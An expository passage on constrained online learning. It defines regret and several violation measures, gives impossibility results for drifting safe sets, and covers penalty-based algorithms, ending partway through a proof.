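# Guaranteeing constraint satisfaction when the safe set drifts during deployment

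## What would a guarantee of staying safe mean when the limits change?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory about systems that act repeatedly and adjust after each act. Most machine learning fits a model to training data and then tests the finished model on fresh data, but online learning alternates between training and testing from one data point to the next. The foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that statistical theory assumes the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, while online learning allows data from any source, even a hostile one.

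In constrained online learning, a system must perform well while respecting limits on what it does. *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2025) lists AI safety, obstacle avoidance in robotics and advertising under a budget among its uses. The limits can change from one act to the next, and the system often learns what a limit was only after acting. Without some prior knowledge, nobody can promise that every act will be safe, because the first act comes before anyone has seen a limit. The theory therefore bounds two totals over a whole run, the performance the system gives up and the amount by which it violates the limits. Both totals come in several versions, and a bound on one version can be very useful or almost useless, depending on the harm in question.

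### One round

The learner is the algorithm that picks the system's actions. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The learner picks an action $x_t$ from a known set $X$ of available actions.
2. The adversary reveals a loss function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$. The learner pays $f_t(x_t)$. The action was safe if $g_t(x_t) \le 0$, and a positive value measures how far outside the limit it was.
3. The learner updates its rule with what it has just seen, and the next round begins.

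The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds. The safe set of round $t$ contains every action with $g_t(x) \le 0$. "Adversary" is the field's word for whatever produces the losses and constraints, such as users, the weather, a regulator or an actual opponent. The theory assumes no pattern in what it produces. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2023) even let the adversary choose after seeing $x_t$. They also show that one constraint per round is enough for this setting, because several constraints can be replaced by their maximum, which is at most 0 exactly when all of them are.

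Step 2 reveals whole functions, so the learner finds out what loss the other actions would have incurred and which of them would have been safe. Real systems often get less feedback than this.

A small example covers most of the ideas. The action $x$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is $-x$, so more is better. Round $t$ has a limit $b_t$, also between 0 and 1, which the learner sees only after choosing. The constraint function is $g_t(x) = x - b_t$, and the safe set is everything from 0 up to $b_t$. Read $x$ as how permissive a system is: an assistant at 0 refuses every borderline request, and at 1 it answers them all. Answering is useful, but on any given day there is a level $b_t$ above which the answers do harm, and the operators work out that level from incident reports the next morning. (Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, proves lower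 bounds with the same actions and the same loss.)

In this moving-limit example, either total is trivial to control alone, so a guarantee is meaningful only if it covers both. Playing 0 in every round gains nothing, but it is a fallback action, like refusing or stopping, that stays safe whatever the limit becomes. Playing 1 in every round gains as much as possible but breaks the limit whenever the limit is below 1.

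### Regret: measuring lost performance

The learner's total loss is not very informative by itself, because an adversary can make any learner look bad. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a two-option example. A learner with a deterministic rule picks A or B each round, and an adversary who knows the rule always makes the other option the right one, so the learner is wrong in all $T$ rounds. But if one adviser always recommends A and another always recommends B, the better of them is wrong in at most $T/2$ rounds. A fair evaluation therefore measures how much worse the learner did than some reasonable alternative on the same sequence of events.

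Regret is the answer to that question. Fix a comparator, which is an action $u$ chosen in hindsight, and subtract its total loss from the learner's:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u) = \big(f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_T(x_T)\big) - \big(f_1(u) + \dots + f_T(u)\big).$$

Regret against one fixed $u$ for all rounds is called static regret. In the constrained problem, the comparator must be safe in every round but the learner can break the limits, so the learner can outperform the comparator and have negative regret. Low regret is therefore not an achievement when the learner's violation is high.

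When limits drift, a learner can also have zero static regret and still miss most of the available value. Suppose the limit is 0.9 in 999 out of 1000 rounds and 0.1 in the other. The only fixed actions that are safe throughout are those up to 0.1, and the best of them gains 100 in total. A learner that plays 0.1 in every round therefore has zero static regret, but it loses almost nine tenths of the 899.2 that an operator who followed the limit would have gained. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed comparator assumes the best action does not change, and that doing well against it becomes meaningless where preferences or market conditions move unpredictably.

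Dynamic regret replaces the fixed $u$ with a sequence $u_1, \dots, u_T$ that may change from round to round, each $u_t$ being safe in its own round. Against the sequence that follows the limit, the learner stuck at 0.1 has dynamic regret 799.2, which reflects its performance much more accurately. No learner can keep up with a comparator that jumps freely every round, since such a comparator in effect sees each round's losses in advance. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore include a term that grows with the comparator's movement, usually measured by path length, $P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|$, the total distance the comparator travels. In the example with one dip, the comparator goes down by 0.8 and back up by 0.8, so its path length is only 1.6.

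Supantha and Sinha distinguish two versions of dynamic regret. Worst-case dynamic regret compares the learner with the best safe action in every round. Universal dynamic regret compares the learner with all safe sequences of actions simultaneously, and the bound for each sequence depends on its path length, which the learner need not know. The universal version is more useful because a sequence that gains slightly less can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose the limit alternates between 0.90 and 0.89 for 1000 rounds, and the regret bound is $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$, where $P_T$ is the path length and $T$ is the number of rounds. This is a common form in these theorems, ignoring constants. Following the limit exactly gains 895 but has a path length of about 10, so the regret bound is about 105 and the learner is guaranteed about 790. Staying at 0.89 gains 890 with a path length of 0, so the regret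 bound is about 32 and the learner is guaranteed about 858. A worst-case bound gives only the first guarantee, while a universal bound lets the analyst use whichever is better.

Another way to account for change is interval regret, which measures static regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) constructs cases in which an algorithm achieves the best possible interval regret but not the best possible dynamic regret.

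### Violation: measuring unsafe acts

The constraint value in round $t$ is $v_t = g_t(x_t)$, which is negative when there is slack and positive when the learner is over the limit. Aggarwal sets out three ways to add up these values, which differ in how far slack in one round can offset excess in another. The last two columns of the table show the resulting totals for two sequences when $T$ is even.

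| Measure | Definition | $-1, +1, -1, +1, \dots$ | $-1$ for the first half, then $+1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard violation | $\sum_t \max(0, v_t)$ | $T/2$ | $T/2$ |
| Budget violation | largest total of $v_t$ over any run of consecutive rounds, or 0 if all are negative | 1 | $T/2$ |
| Terminal violation | $\max(0, \sum_t v_t)$ | 0 | 0 |

In the moving-limit example, the alternating values come from a learner that plays 0 when the limit is 1, then 1 when the limit is 0. Half of its actions are as unsafe as possible, yet terminal violation is 0. The other sequence comes from a system that is very cautious for the first half of its deployment and reckless for the rest. Terminal violation is still 0, but budget violation detects the problem because it can be measured over a run of rounds that starts after the cautious period ends. Terminal violation never exceeds budget violation, and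 budget violation never exceeds hard violation.

Budget violation can be pictured with a battery that starts full, drains when the system uses more than its allowance and recharges when it uses less, but never beyond full. If $S_t$ is how far below full the battery is after round $t$, then $S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + v_t)$, and the budget violation is the largest value that $S_t$ reaches. A budget violation of 5 therefore means that a battery of capacity 5 would have covered all the overuse. Aggarwal gives another example, a credit line repaid from later savings. Budget violation is the right measure for energy, money or bandwidth, while terminal violation fits a quota checked once, at the end of the year.

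Safe behavior at other times does not offset an injury. If a robot hits someone on Tuesday, keeping well clear of people on Monday does not make up for it. Likewise, an assistant that refused harmless questions all morning has not offset one dangerous answer in the afternoon. Harms like these call for hard violation. But hard violation adds up the sizes of the excesses, so a thousand excesses of 0.001 count the same as a single excess of 1. It also depends on the units of $g_t$, so doubling the constraint function doubles the violation even though the safe set stays the same.

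The abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, has more than one meaning. Sinha and Vaze, and most papers on adversarial constraints, use it for hard violation, while Aggarwal uses it for terminal violation. The same CCV rate in two papers can therefore be a very different guarantee.

### What the theorems assume

Nearly all the results rest on some selection from five assumptions:

- Convexity: the set of actions has no dents or holes, and a straight line between two points on the graph of a loss or constraint function never passes below the graph.
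- Bounded slope $G$: moving the action by a distance $d$ changes any loss or constraint value by at most $Gd$.
- Bounded diameter $D$: no two available actions are further than $D$ apart.
- Common feasibility: at least one fixed action is safe in every round.
- Strict-feasibility margin, or Slater's condition: some fixed action satisfies every constraint with at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ to spare.

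The moving-limit example satisfies the first three with $G = D = 1$. Common feasibility holds because 0 is always safe. A margin of $\varepsilon$ exists if the limit never falls below $\varepsilon$.

Under convexity, the slope at the action taken gives information about distant actions, and any mixture of two safe actions is safe. If a round has any safe action, the learner's action is within the diameter $D$ of it, so with slope at most $G$, the violation in that round is at most $GD$.

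Orabona considers it reasonable to restrict the kind of loss function, since the designer usually has some say in it, but unreasonable to assume knowledge of the future, which nobody controls. By this standard, common feasibility looks suspicious because it is an assumption about limits that nobody has set yet. Common feasibility is nevertheless standard in Sinha and Vaze's field, and they liken it to the realizability assumption in learning theory (that some rule in the class under study fits the data perfectly). It is harmless for a system with a true fallback action, but may be false for a system where refusing or stopping can itself do harm.

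Slater's condition requires an action that satisfies the constraints by some margin $\varepsilon$, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of a safe action. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, note that an earlier violation bound for randomly drawn constraints is of order $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$, so shrinking the margin from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound a hundred times larger. Sinha and Vaze object that the condition rules out every constraint function that is never negative, such as one that equals 0 when the action is safe and otherwise equals the size of the violation.

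### Growth rates and the basic algorithm

A total over $T$ rounds is $O(\sqrt{T})$ if it stays below some fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ however long the run. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round tends to zero. With a multiple of 1, the bound allows a total of 100 over ten thousand rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

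This rate is a good result for regret, because the learner catches up with the comparator on average. It is less reassuring for violation, because the total keeps rising even as the average falls, and the bound does not determine how the total is spread across rounds. In the moving-limit example, a hard violation of 1000 over a million rounds could come from a million tiny excesses or from a thousand rounds at the worst possible level.

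The standard way to get $O(\sqrt{T})$ regret is online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003. After each round, the learner computes the gradient of the loss it has just seen, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. If the learner did worse than the comparator in that round, convexity implies that the step points at least partly towards the comparator. The learner cannot keep getting closer forever, so its excess loss is limited, apart from an error due to the length of the steps. Hazan's textbook shows that with step size $D/(G\sqrt{t})$ the regret is at most $\frac{3}{2}GD\sqrt{T}$, whatever the losses. It also shows that no algorithm can improve on the order $GD\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, even when the losses are random draws from one fixed distribution.

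If a step lands outside the set of available actions, projection moves it to the nearest point of the set. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, projection clips 1.2 to 1. When the set is convex, projection never takes the learner further from any point inside it, so it does not undo the step's progress. But projection requires a known set. The learner is given $X$ at the start, while the safe sets are revealed over time, so it can project onto past safe sets but not onto the next one.

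### A shrinking safe set and a moving one

Under common feasibility, meaning that some action is safe in every round, the learner can discard any action that has ever been unsafe without losing the always-safe action it is looking for. Let $S_t$ be the intersection of all the safe sets up to round $t$. These intersections are convex and nested, so $S_t$ lies inside $S_{t-1}$, and each one contains every action that is safe throughout. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) uses this structure in its algorithm, which takes a gradient step and then projects onto the latest intersection.

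In the moving-limit example $S_t$ runs from 0 to the lowest limit so far, and a learner that starts at 1 and follows this recipe always plays the lowest limit it has seen. Four rounds look like this:

| Round | Action | Limit, revealed afterwards | Excess over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | none |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The hard violation is 0.5, the distance from the starting point of 1 to the lowest limit of 0.5, because whenever the learner exceeds a limit, it then moves down by exactly the excess, and it never moves back up. The hard violation therefore cannot exceed 1 over any number of rounds. Static regret is never positive either, since the learner always plays at least as high as the lowest limit of the whole run. When the limit loosened in round 3, the learner did not move up, but this does not add to its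 regret against a fixed comparator.

The problem is harder in more than one dimension. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, give everyday examples of a shrinking set, such as when a safety certificate excludes a previously allowed action or a resource estimate tightens. They note that if the learner knew the final set, it could run an ordinary online algorithm inside it and never violate anything. Instead, it sees only larger sets that close in on the final one, and it sees each of them a round late. The violation in a round is then at most $G$ times the distance between the point it played and the next one, which lies inside the updated set. In one dimension the cuts can only push the learner one way along a line of length 1, but in several dimensions they can come from different directions and push it back and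 forth, so the total distance can be much greater than $D$.

The safe set can also move rather than shrink. If too much caution is harmful too, as when an assistant refuses a question in a medical emergency, the action needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose the action must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 for the first half of the run and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the second half. No single action is safe throughout, so static regret has no comparator. After the change, the intersection of the limits seen so far is empty, so there is nothing to project onto. Supantha and Sinha therefore drop common feasibility and compare the learner with sequences whose every action is safe in its own round.

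Discarding every action that was once unsafe is now the wrong policy, because such an action may later become the only safe one. A learner could instead play the top of the most recent window. If the window jumps up once, the learner is still playing 0.3 and misses by 0.3, regardless of how long the run is. If the window later jumps back, the learner is playing 0.8 and misses by 0.5. Each round trip therefore adds 0.8 to the hard violation, and a window that switches every round adds 0.4 per round on average, which is linear in $T$. The total is no longer bounded by 1, because a moving set can make the learner's action unsafe repeatedly, whereas a set that only shrinks can move its boundary only a limited distance.

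## Which guarantees are impossible?

No learner can keep its violation sublinear if a coin flip sets the window's position each round, because past windows don't help predict the next one. If the window instead switches every round, a learner that plays the top of the last window still fails, but one that notices the pattern could anticipate each switch.

### Limits set by a coin

Actions again lie between 0 and 1. In each round a fair coin picks one of two constraints, $x \le 1/4$ or $x \ge 3/4$, and the learner sees the result only after acting. The constraint functions are $x - 1/4$ and $3/4 - x$, so the expected constraint value of an action $x$ is

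$$\tfrac12\left(x - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac34 - x\right) = \tfrac14.$$

The $x$ cancels because moving towards one limit means moving away from the other by the same amount. After $T$ rounds the expected total is $T/4$ whatever rule the learner follows, even a randomized one, because the coin is independent of the action. Even terminal violation, the most lenient of the three measures, is therefore at least $T/4$ in expectation. An adversary that knows the learner's rule doesn't need the coin, because some fixed sequence of tosses is at least as bad for that learner as the average sequence, and the adversary can use that one.

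This example has no loss function, so the learner can't become safer by giving up performance. Yet every round has plenty of safe actions, and someone who saw each coin flip before acting would never break a limit. They would have to cross the gap of 1/2 in about half the rounds, giving a path length of about $T/4$.

Common feasibility excludes the example, because no action satisfies both constraints. But a coin toss can still force regret and violation when common feasibility holds. Sinha and Vaze use a similar coin in a space with $T$ dimensions, where each round constrains a new coordinate. One point then satisfies all $T$ constraints, but earlier tosses don't help the learner predict the next one. The learner chooses from a box with sides of length $1/\sqrt{T}$, which keeps its diameter at 1, so each toss adds regret and hard violation of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over $T$ rounds, both are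 of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### A comparator that can borrow

Even when a fixed safe action exists, the learner can fail because the comparator is too strong. For something like a yearly budget, the natural comparator is the best fixed action whose constraint values add up to at most 0 over the whole run. Such an action may exceed the limit for a while if it makes up for this later. Take actions between 0 and 1 again, an even $T$, and two possible futures:

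| Rounds | Loss | Constraint value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half | $-x$ | $x$ |
| Second half, case A | 0 | $-x$ |
| Second half, case B | 0 | 0 |

In case A, every fixed action's violations are cancelled by slack in other rounds, so the comparator is action 1, which gains $T/2$. In case B, the violations from the first half are never cancelled, so only action 0 satisfies the constraint, and it gains nothing.

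Suppose the learner's actions in the first half average $a$. This average can't depend on the case, because the two cases look identical until the second half begins. In case A the learner's regret is $(1-a)T/2$. In case B its violation is $aT/2$, and nothing it does in the second half can change that. These add up to $T/2$, so at least one of them is $T/4$ or more. (For a randomized learner, $a$ is the expected average, and the same argument applies.) To keep violation sublinear in both cases, the learner must keep $a$ close to 0, which makes its regret in case A close to $T/2$.

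Neely and Yu (2017) describe the general difficulty in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints*. Any algorithm that is nearly optimal at time $T$ has made decisions that lead to a large violation at time $2T$, and it could have satisfied the constraint at $2T$ only by being far from optimal at $T$.

### The original theorem

The impossibility goes back to a two-by-two game in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009). The learner picks a row, and an adversary called Nature picks a column. The learner's long-run average penalty must not exceed 0.

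| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Row 2 | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Row 1 always pays more, but it breaks the limit when Nature plays column 2. Let $q$ be the fraction of rounds in which Nature plays column 2. The reward-in-hindsight, $r^*(q)$, is the best average reward that a fixed mix of rows could have earned against that fraction while keeping the average penalty at or below 0. If $q \le 1/2$, the learner could have played row 1 throughout, so $r^*(q) = 1$. If $q$ is larger, the best mix uses row 1 in a fraction $1/(2q)$ of the rounds, and

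$$r^*(q) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2q} - q,$$

which falls to 0 at $q = 1$.

Nature plays column 2 until the learner's overall share of row 1 is at most 3/4, then plays column 1 for the same number of rounds, and repeats. If the share stays above 3/4, Nature plays column 2 forever and the learner's average penalty ends up at least 1/2. Whenever the share does fall to 3/4, the cycle ends with both columns played equally often, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1. At least half of the rounds up to that point came before Nature's switch to column 1, and the learner played row 1 in at most 3/4 of them. Even if it played row 1 in every round after the switch, its overall share of row 1 and its average reward are both at most 7/8. Regret is therefore at least 1/8 per round at the end of every cycle, so it can't be sublinear.

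The learner can attain the convex hull of $r^*$, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. In this game the hull is the line $1 - q$, so when Nature plays both columns equally often, the learner can secure an average of 1/2, where the comparator would get 1. Mannor and colleagues prove that the hull is attainable in every game of this kind in which, for each mix of columns, some mix of rows meets the constraint on average. They also show that with a single constraint, no continuous target above the hull is attainable, but they leave open whether this holds for several constraints.

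One of their strategies helps explain the gap between 1 and 1/2. The learner forecasts Nature's next column with calibrated probabilities, meaning that when it forecasts column 2 with probability 0.7, column 2 turns up in 70% of those rounds. It then plays the best mix of rows that would satisfy the constraint if the forecast were exact. Suppose the forecasts are perfect and each column comes up in half the rounds. The learner earns 1 in the column 1 rounds and 0 in the column 2 rounds, an average of 1/2. The comparator earns 1 in every round because it uses the slack from column 1 to offset the excess in column 2. The learner meets the constraint separately for each forecast, so it never relies on slack that might not arrive.

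The obstacle disappears if penalties depend only on the learner's row, because then the limits don't change. It also disappears if the constraints are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, because the first half of the run then provides information about the second. Neely and Yu's algorithm handles random constraints of this kind in expectation. For cases between random and fully adversarial constraints, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) seeks bounds that worsen gradually as an adversary corrupts the constraints more.

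The same difficulty arises with budgets. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that picks among options with adversarial rewards and costs. No algorithm in this setting has sublinear regret against the best fixed mix of options that meets the budget in expectation, so the paper uses a different comparator, as is usual in this literature.

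### Requiring the comparator to be safe in every round

Neely and Yu, and later Sinha and Vaze, compare the learner only with fixed actions that are safe in every round. In the two-case example, the constraint value is $x$ throughout the first half, so the only such action in either case is 0. A learner that plays 0 has no regret and no violation. Choosing the comparator with knowledge of the second half no longer gives it an advantage, and algorithms can keep both total regret and total violation close to $\sqrt{T}$.

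Regret is small here partly because the comparator performs poorly. In case A, a fixed action could have gained $T/2$ and balanced the constraint exactly, while the new comparator gains nothing. *Cautious Regret Minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) points out that an adversary can disqualify an action by making it slightly unsafe once. The paper simulates an advertiser who bids for clicks on one website, with random prices and a fixed total budget. A comparator that must stay within its share of the budget in every round has to bid low enough for the most expensive round. It did up to 85% worse than a comparator that only had to balance the budget by the end, so an advertiser with low regret against it could still have done poorly.

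### Safety over a window

A compromise is to require that the comparator's constraint values add up to at most 0 over every run of $S$ consecutive rounds. With $S = 1$ it must be safe in every round, and with $S = T$ it can borrow freely. The earlier example with a limit of 0.9 in 999 rounds and 0.1 in the other gives an idea of the difference:

| Window $S$ | Best fixed action | Its total gain |
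| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 820 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 892 |
| 1000 | 0.8992 | 899.2 |

A window of ten rounds already recovers most of the value. But in the round with the dip, the action 0.82 exceeds the limit by 0.72, so this comparator makes sense only when slack in nearby rounds can offset the harm.

A longer window usually helps the comparator, but not always. Liakopoulos and colleagues give an example with prices of 10, 0 and 8 over three rounds and a budget of 10 per round. The comparator can buy 1 unit per round with a one-round window and 2 with a two-round window, but only 5/3 with a three-round window, because that window includes both expensive rounds.

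For any window $S$ that grows more slowly than $T$, their algorithm has regret $O(ST/V + \sqrt{T})$ and terminal violation $O(\sqrt{VT})$, where $V$ is a parameter between $S$ and $T$ that sets how much weight the algorithm gives to performance. With a million rounds, a window of 100 and $V = 10{,}000$, the bounds are about 11,000 for regret and 100,000 for violation, or 0.1 violation per round, ignoring constants. With a window of $T^{0.8}$, about 63,000 rounds, their suggested $V$ gives regret of order $T^{0.9}$ and violation of order $T^{0.95}$. Both are sublinear, but over a million rounds the violation bound is still about 0.5 per round. The guarantee therefore becomes weak well before $S$ reaches $T$, where the impossibility theorem applies.

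Sinha and Vaze study windows without any loss function, so that the learner only has to satisfy constraints. They bound budget violation, which is stricter than terminal violation, by

$$O\left(\max(\sqrt{ST},\, S)\right),$$

and their algorithm doesn't need to know $S$. For a window of 100 and a million rounds, this is about 10,000, again ignoring constants. Liakopoulos and colleagues get the same order for terminal violation by setting $V = S$, but their regret bound is then linear, so they too have effectively given up on performance.

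The proof uses the battery from the previous section. Let $Q_t$ be how far the battery is below full after round $t$. Since $Q_t^2$ grows by at most $2Q_t\,g_t(x_t)$ in a round, the algorithm runs online gradient descent on the constraint functions with weights $2Q_t$. The learner then does nearly as well on these weighted constraints as any fixed action that is safe over windows. That action's weighted total over a window would be at most 0 if $Q_t$ stayed constant, but $Q_t$ can change by up to $F$ per round, where $F$ is the largest possible size of a constraint value, and so by up to $FS$ within a window. This change adds an error of order $F^2S$ per round and $F^2ST$ over the run. $Q_t^2$ is therefore of order $ST$ when $S$ is at most $T$, and taking the square root gives the bound.

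### When every fixed action fails

Sinha and Vaze also drop the assumption that any fixed action is safe, even over windows. Let $M_T$ be the budget violation of the best fixed action, in units of $F$. (They write $P_T$, which here already stands for path length.) The same algorithm, again with no loss function, has budget violation

$$O\left(M_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right).$$

If the best fixed action has a total violation of 1000 over a million rounds, the bound is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The learner might violate the limits a hundred times as much as the best fixed action, though its average violation per round still tends to zero if $M_T$ is sublinear. In the coin example, every fixed action has a total violation of about $T/4$, so $M_T$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound is also linear, as it must be.

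### A guaranteed fraction of the reward

Another way around the impossibility is to keep the demanding comparator and accept only part of its reward. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. They assume that some fixed action, or a random mix of actions, keeps a margin of at least $\rho > 0$ in every round. The comparator only has to satisfy the constraint in total. Their learner earns at least

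$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

of the comparator's reward, minus a term of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ up to logarithms. Its terminal violation is of the same order.

To see where the fraction comes from, mix the action that has the margin, with weight $1/(1+\rho)$, and the comparator's action, with weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The first has a constraint value of at most $-\rho$ and the second at most 1, so the mix has an expected value of at most

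$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,(-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,(1) = 0$$

in every round. Since rewards are never negative, the mix earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of what the comparator earns. In a convex problem the mix is itself an action that is safe in every round, so an algorithm with low regret against such actions gets the fraction automatically. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of mix for problems in which actions also move the system between states. Its violation bound doesn't depend on $\rho$, although the fraction still does.

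The fraction is never more than one half, because $\rho$ can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.1 guarantees about 9% of the comparator's reward, and a margin of 0.01 about 1%. In the two-case example, no action has any slack in the first half, so $\rho = 0$ and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, obtain the same fraction, $\rho/(1+\rho)$, of an even larger reward: what the best fixed action would earn if it ignored the constraints. They prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee more. The limit applies even when the constraints are fixed. Suppose one action has no reward and a constraint value of $-\rho$, and another has a reward of 1 and a constraint value of 1. A learner that plays the second action in a fraction $y$ of the rounds has an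 average reward of $y$ and an average constraint value of $y - (1-y)\rho$, which is at most 0 only if $y \le \rho/(1+\rho)$. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) still targets this fraction.

Knowing the margin $\rho$ also matters. Castiglioni and colleagues let their learner pursue reward until its total violation is roughly the most that the remaining rounds could offset at the assumed margin, after which it ignores reward and works only on the constraint. This requires a lower bound on $\rho$ in advance, and their theorem requires that bound to be at least $2T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.2 over ten thousand rounds. The learner can estimate the margin from early rounds when constraints are random, but not when they are adversarial, because a large margin may shrink later.

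Bernasconi and colleagues remove this requirement. Their algorithm has one component that chooses actions and another that sets the penalty for violation, and both must have low regret over every stretch of rounds. Low regret over the whole run is not enough. In a run with three equal parts, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per round in the first part and a second action does so in the second part, so a learner that switches in time collects twice as much reward as any fixed action. In the last part, neither action gives any reward, and both exceed the limit by 1 in every round. The learner can keep playing them and still have low regret over the whole run, because its earlier surplus offsets the regret it is now building up, and its violation grows linearly. Low regret over every stretch prevents this, since a surplus from the first two parts doesn't count in the last.

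### Fallback actions

The practical way to secure common feasibility is to include a fallback action. Neely and Yu give the example of allocating no power or resources, which leaves every constraint slack. In Castiglioni and colleagues' auctions, an advertiser can bid 0 and spend nothing, whatever the other bidders do. The margin is the budget per round, which the advertiser knows from the start. An advertiser whose budget per round is 30% of the maximum spend is guaranteed 30% of the best reward, up to a term of order $\sqrt{T}$.

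Common feasibility requires only a fallback that just satisfies the constraint, but the constant-fraction guarantee requires one that satisfies it by a margin. Using the fallback can also mean losing value. Once the advertiser's algorithm switches to reducing its accumulated violation, it moves towards bidding 0 and may miss valuable opportunities for the rest of the campaign.

Doing nothing is not a fallback if the constraints also require the system to act. Castiglioni and colleagues discuss an advertiser who must reach several demographic groups in set proportions. A bid of 0 reaches nobody, so it violates the constraint. They suggest that the platform could create a fallback by offering a buyout price at which the advertiser is sure to win the slots it needs, but they leave open whether this would be workable for platforms and advertisers.

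The coin example has no fallback for the same reason. An action low enough for one round is too low for another. A designer facing this can look for a new action that satisfies both kinds of limit, as the buyout price would. If there isn't one, no algorithm can guarantee a sublinear bound without some restriction on how the limits move.

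## How can a learner keep both loss and violation small?

Under common feasibility, the standard way to keep both regret and hard violation close to $\sqrt{T}$ is to add a penalty for each violation to the loss. The learner can then run ordinary online gradient descent without knowing the safe sets in advance, but the size of the penalty is difficult to set.

### A fixed penalty fails

Suppose the learner replaces each loss with $f_t(x) + w\max(0, g_t(x))$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. These penalized losses are convex and their slope is at most $(1+w)G$, so gradient descent on them has regret at most $\frac32(1+w)GD\sqrt{T}$. An always-safe comparator pays no penalty, so

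$$\mathrm{Regret}_T + w\cdot\mathrm{Violation}_T \le \tfrac32(1+w)GD\sqrt{T},$$

where both terms on the left refer to the original losses and constraints.

This inequality does not guarantee that both totals stay small. Regret can be as low as $-GDT$, because unsafe actions may earn far more than safe ones, so the inequality allows a violation of order $T/w$, which is linear in $T$ when $w$ is constant. Raising $w$ to $\sqrt{T}$ reduces the violation to order $\sqrt{T}$, but the right-hand side and the regret bound are then of order $T$.

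Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, prove that the failure is not just a weakness of the bound. For any constant weight, some sequence of losses and some constraint make either regret or violation linear. This happens in the moving-limit example if the limit is fixed at 1/2 and the constraint function is $(x - 1/2)/(2w)$, for a weight $w$ of at least 1/2. The penalty for going further over the limit is then half of what the learner gains, so it stays at 1 forever. They attribute the failure to the fixed weight, which does not depend on the learner's past behavior.

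### A penalty that grows with past violation

Sinha and Vaze make the weight depend on a running total of violation. They first divide all losses and constraints by $2GD$, so that no scaled function varies by more than 1/2 over the available actions. Let $\tilde f_t$ be the scaled loss and $\tilde g_t$ the positive part of the scaled constraint. After acting in round $t$, the learner does three things:

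1. It adds the new violation to the running total, $Q_t = Q_{t-1} + \tilde g_t(x_t)$, starting from $Q_0 = 0$.
2. It forms the surrogate loss $\hat f_t(x) = V\tilde f_t(x) + \Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x)$, where $\Phi(Q) = e^{\lambda Q} - 1$ and $V$ is the weight on performance.
3. It takes one gradient step on the surrogate loss and projects the result onto the set $X$ of available actions.

The function $\Phi$ is a Lyapunov function, control theory's term for a single number that grows as a system moves away from its desired state. Its slope $\Phi'(Q) = \lambda e^{\lambda Q}$ is the penalty on a violation, which grows exponentially with the running total $Q$.

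Since the price changes, the slopes of the surrogate losses change too, and nobody knows in advance how steep they will get. The algorithm therefore uses AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that shortens its steps as it meets steeper slopes. If $G_t$ is the slope of the surrogate in round $t$, the step size is $D/\sqrt{2(G_1^2 + \dots + G_t^2)}$. Sinha and Vaze quote a standard result that the regret of this method on any convex losses is at most

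$$\sqrt{2}\,D\sqrt{G_1^2 + \dots + G_T^2}.$$

### The central inequality

The proof starts with how much $\Phi$ can rise in one round. Because $\Phi$ is convex, its rise from $Q_{t-1}$ to $Q_t$ is at most its slope at the upper end times the distance:

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) \le \Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x_t).$$

The right-hand side is exactly the penalty in the surrogate loss. Now take a comparator $x^*$ that is safe in every round, so that $\tilde g_t(x^*) = 0$. Adding the difference in losses to both sides gives

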